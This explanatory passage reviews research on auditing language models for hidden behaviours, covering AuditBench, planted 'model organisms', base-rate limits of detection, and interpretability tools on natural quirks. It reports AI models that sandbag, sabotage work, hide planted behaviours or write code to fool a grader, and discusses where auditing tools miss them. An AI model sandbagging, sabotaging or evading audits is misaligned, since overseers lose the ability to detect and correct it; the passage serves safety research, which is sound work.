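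The overall rates depend on which behaviours are chosen. Through conversation alone, the agent identified models with an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs (94 per cent), but models that give in to users who are wrong in only 17 of 64 (27 per cent). A benchmark made of only one of these behaviours would have had that behaviour's rate as its baseline. Nobody knows which mix of behaviours would resemble the faults that arise in real models.

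The agent may also find a real fault that nobody planted. Llama had quirks before Sheshadri and colleagues modified it, and an agent that reports one of those instead of the planted behaviour fails the test.

### Are planted behaviours easier to find?

Developers usually plant a behaviour by training a finished model further on a narrow topic. This can leave strong traces of the topic in the activations that a simple tool can detect, even when the model is processing unrelated text. Natural faults may be spread more widely through a model, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that this could make them harder to find.

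In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the method of planting a behaviour matters. A "model organism" is the field's name for a model with a planted behaviour. They gave small models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of bringing up submarines in military discussions. They planted each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training so that the models showed it about equally often.

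The quirk was still much easier to detect in some versions than in others. Results from four white-box methods varied with the training, the quirk and the type of model. The researchers' most realistic method worked the quirk into data from the model's original training, and often produced the hardest models to interpret. Models that learned a quirk by imitating another model's answers were generally harder still. So a tool can score well on a set of planted behaviours because of how somebody planted them. These models had only about a billion parameters, though, and the effect may differ in larger ones.

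Planting can also make a behaviour harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 small models, each with a hidden rule for making a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy a car. Planting the rules had damaged other abilities, including conversation, on which the models scored 85.7 per cent as high as the original model. The researchers then planted the same rules with a gentler method. The logit lens, a tool that translates a model's intermediate activations into the words they would predict, improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most.

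This is a correlation, and it held clearly for only one of the nine tools they tried. But it means nobody can correct the scores by assuming planted behaviours are always easier to detect. Strong traces help researchers find them, while damage to the model may hide them from some tools.

Shenoy and colleagues normally trained the adapter on one model and then used it on versions with added behaviours. For two behaviours, they also trained the adapter on a model that already had the behaviour, without including that fact in the training data. The model then described the behaviour in 8 to 10 per cent of answers, compared with 22 to 26 per cent when they added the behaviour after training the adapter. Natural faults are often present from the start, so the adapter would probably find fewer of them than its AuditBench score suggests.

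### Knowing that there is something to find

Every AuditBench model has a hidden behaviour, and the agent is told to identify it. A real auditor doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and has to consider false alarms.

Results from the sandbagging models illustrate the difference. With the adapter, they claimed some form of sandbagging in 33.0 per cent of answers. Similar models that had other faults but didn't sandbag did so in 15.8 per cent. Shenoy and colleagues reasonably call this a promising signal, since earlier methods had found none. But suppose that one model in a hundred sandbags. A single such answer multiplies the odds by 33.0 ÷ 15.8, or about 2.1:

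odds after one answer = (1 ÷ 99) × 2.1 ≈ 0.021

The probability that the model sandbags has risen from 1 per cent to about 2 per cent. An auditor can ask many more questions, but the answers come from the same model and may all be wrong for the same reason.

Anthropic ran a blind test in which a human auditor, working with an AI agent, had to predict which of five models sabotaged work. Two of the five were ordinary models, so the test could reveal false alarms as well as misses, but two were too few to show how common false alarms are. The three that did sabotage work had not been trained to conceal it, which made the task easier.

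### Odd behaviour that nobody planted

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) searched models' answers to real users for odd behaviour instead of planting it. Their system has a model answer each prompt 30 times, picks out something unexpected in the answers, and then edits the prompt to find out what causes it.

In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B gave the range as 2 to 9 for a line of code that produces random numbers from 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 answers when the code's two inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b", so the names triggered the error. An investigation like this costs one or two dollars. It identifies the trigger and not the mechanism, but even the trigger can be hard to guess in advance.

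The researchers turned thousands of such experiments into a test of interpretability tools. An AI agent read a conversation and estimated how likely a particular edit was to change the behaviour. Some agents could also use one of three tools for reading activations, including a sparse autoencoder. All three had helped auditors find planted behaviours.

None of the three tools improved the predictions, and this held for two target models and for agents based on models from three companies. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviours are easier because they show up as something out of place. If a model is keeping the word "ship" secret, for example, a tool may detect ships in a conversation that doesn't mention them. In the natural cases, the cause was in the prompt, where the agent could already see it. The agent needed evidence of whether the cause and the behaviour were connected,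 which the tools rarely provided. Descriptions from one tool stated the connection for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed the behaviour.

This is probably the most worrying of the results for white-box tools, but it covers a limited use of them. The agents could read activations but not change them, because changing them would have come close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. They therefore couldn't use ablations or swaps, which provide much of the best evidence about mechanisms. Most of the behaviours were also simple mistakes or odd choices. Karvonen and colleagues think more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, may be represented more clearly inside the model, though they don't find their result encouraging for harder cases.

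### Comparing contests with case studies

Case studies typically describe what researchers found with a tool, but not what they could have found without it. This can make a tool look more useful than it is, as one AuditBench result shows. In a group of models that were hostile to AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone, in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, and in 15 of 16 by having the model continue raw text. Across the whole benchmark, sparse autoencoders hardly helped.

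Karvonen and colleagues re-examined four published case studies of one of the tools they had tested. In each, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour, without the tool. Anthropic had described one of the four behaviours, a model planning its rhymes, in 2025, so Opus may have read the answer. A guess also still has to be tested, and testing the one about rhymes required intervening inside the model.

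Anthropic also uses such tools in system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. Karvonen and colleagues note that most of the case studies in these reports don't compare the tools' results with what somebody could learn from the transcript alone. Readers generally can't tell how much the tools added.

The success rates can't be compared directly. Lindsey and colleagues' figure of about a quarter is for explaining how a model reached an answer. AuditBench's 58 per cent is the share of runs in which an agent correctly named a behaviour, without having to explain it. An auditing run succeeds when the agent identifies the odd behaviour, which is usually where work on explaining an anomaly begins.

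It makes more sense to compare how much the tools helped. Published case studies suggest that looking inside a model is often what solves the problem, and in Anthropic's 2025 game it did seem to matter a great deal. In AuditBench, white-box tools raised scores by about 7 points on the easiest models but lowered them on many of the others. On natural behaviours, tools that read activations gave no measurable benefit. These tests mostly measure how well solvers find or predict behaviour, so they could underrate tools that are better at explaining it. No large contest seems to have required solvers to find the mechanism behind a known odd behaviour.
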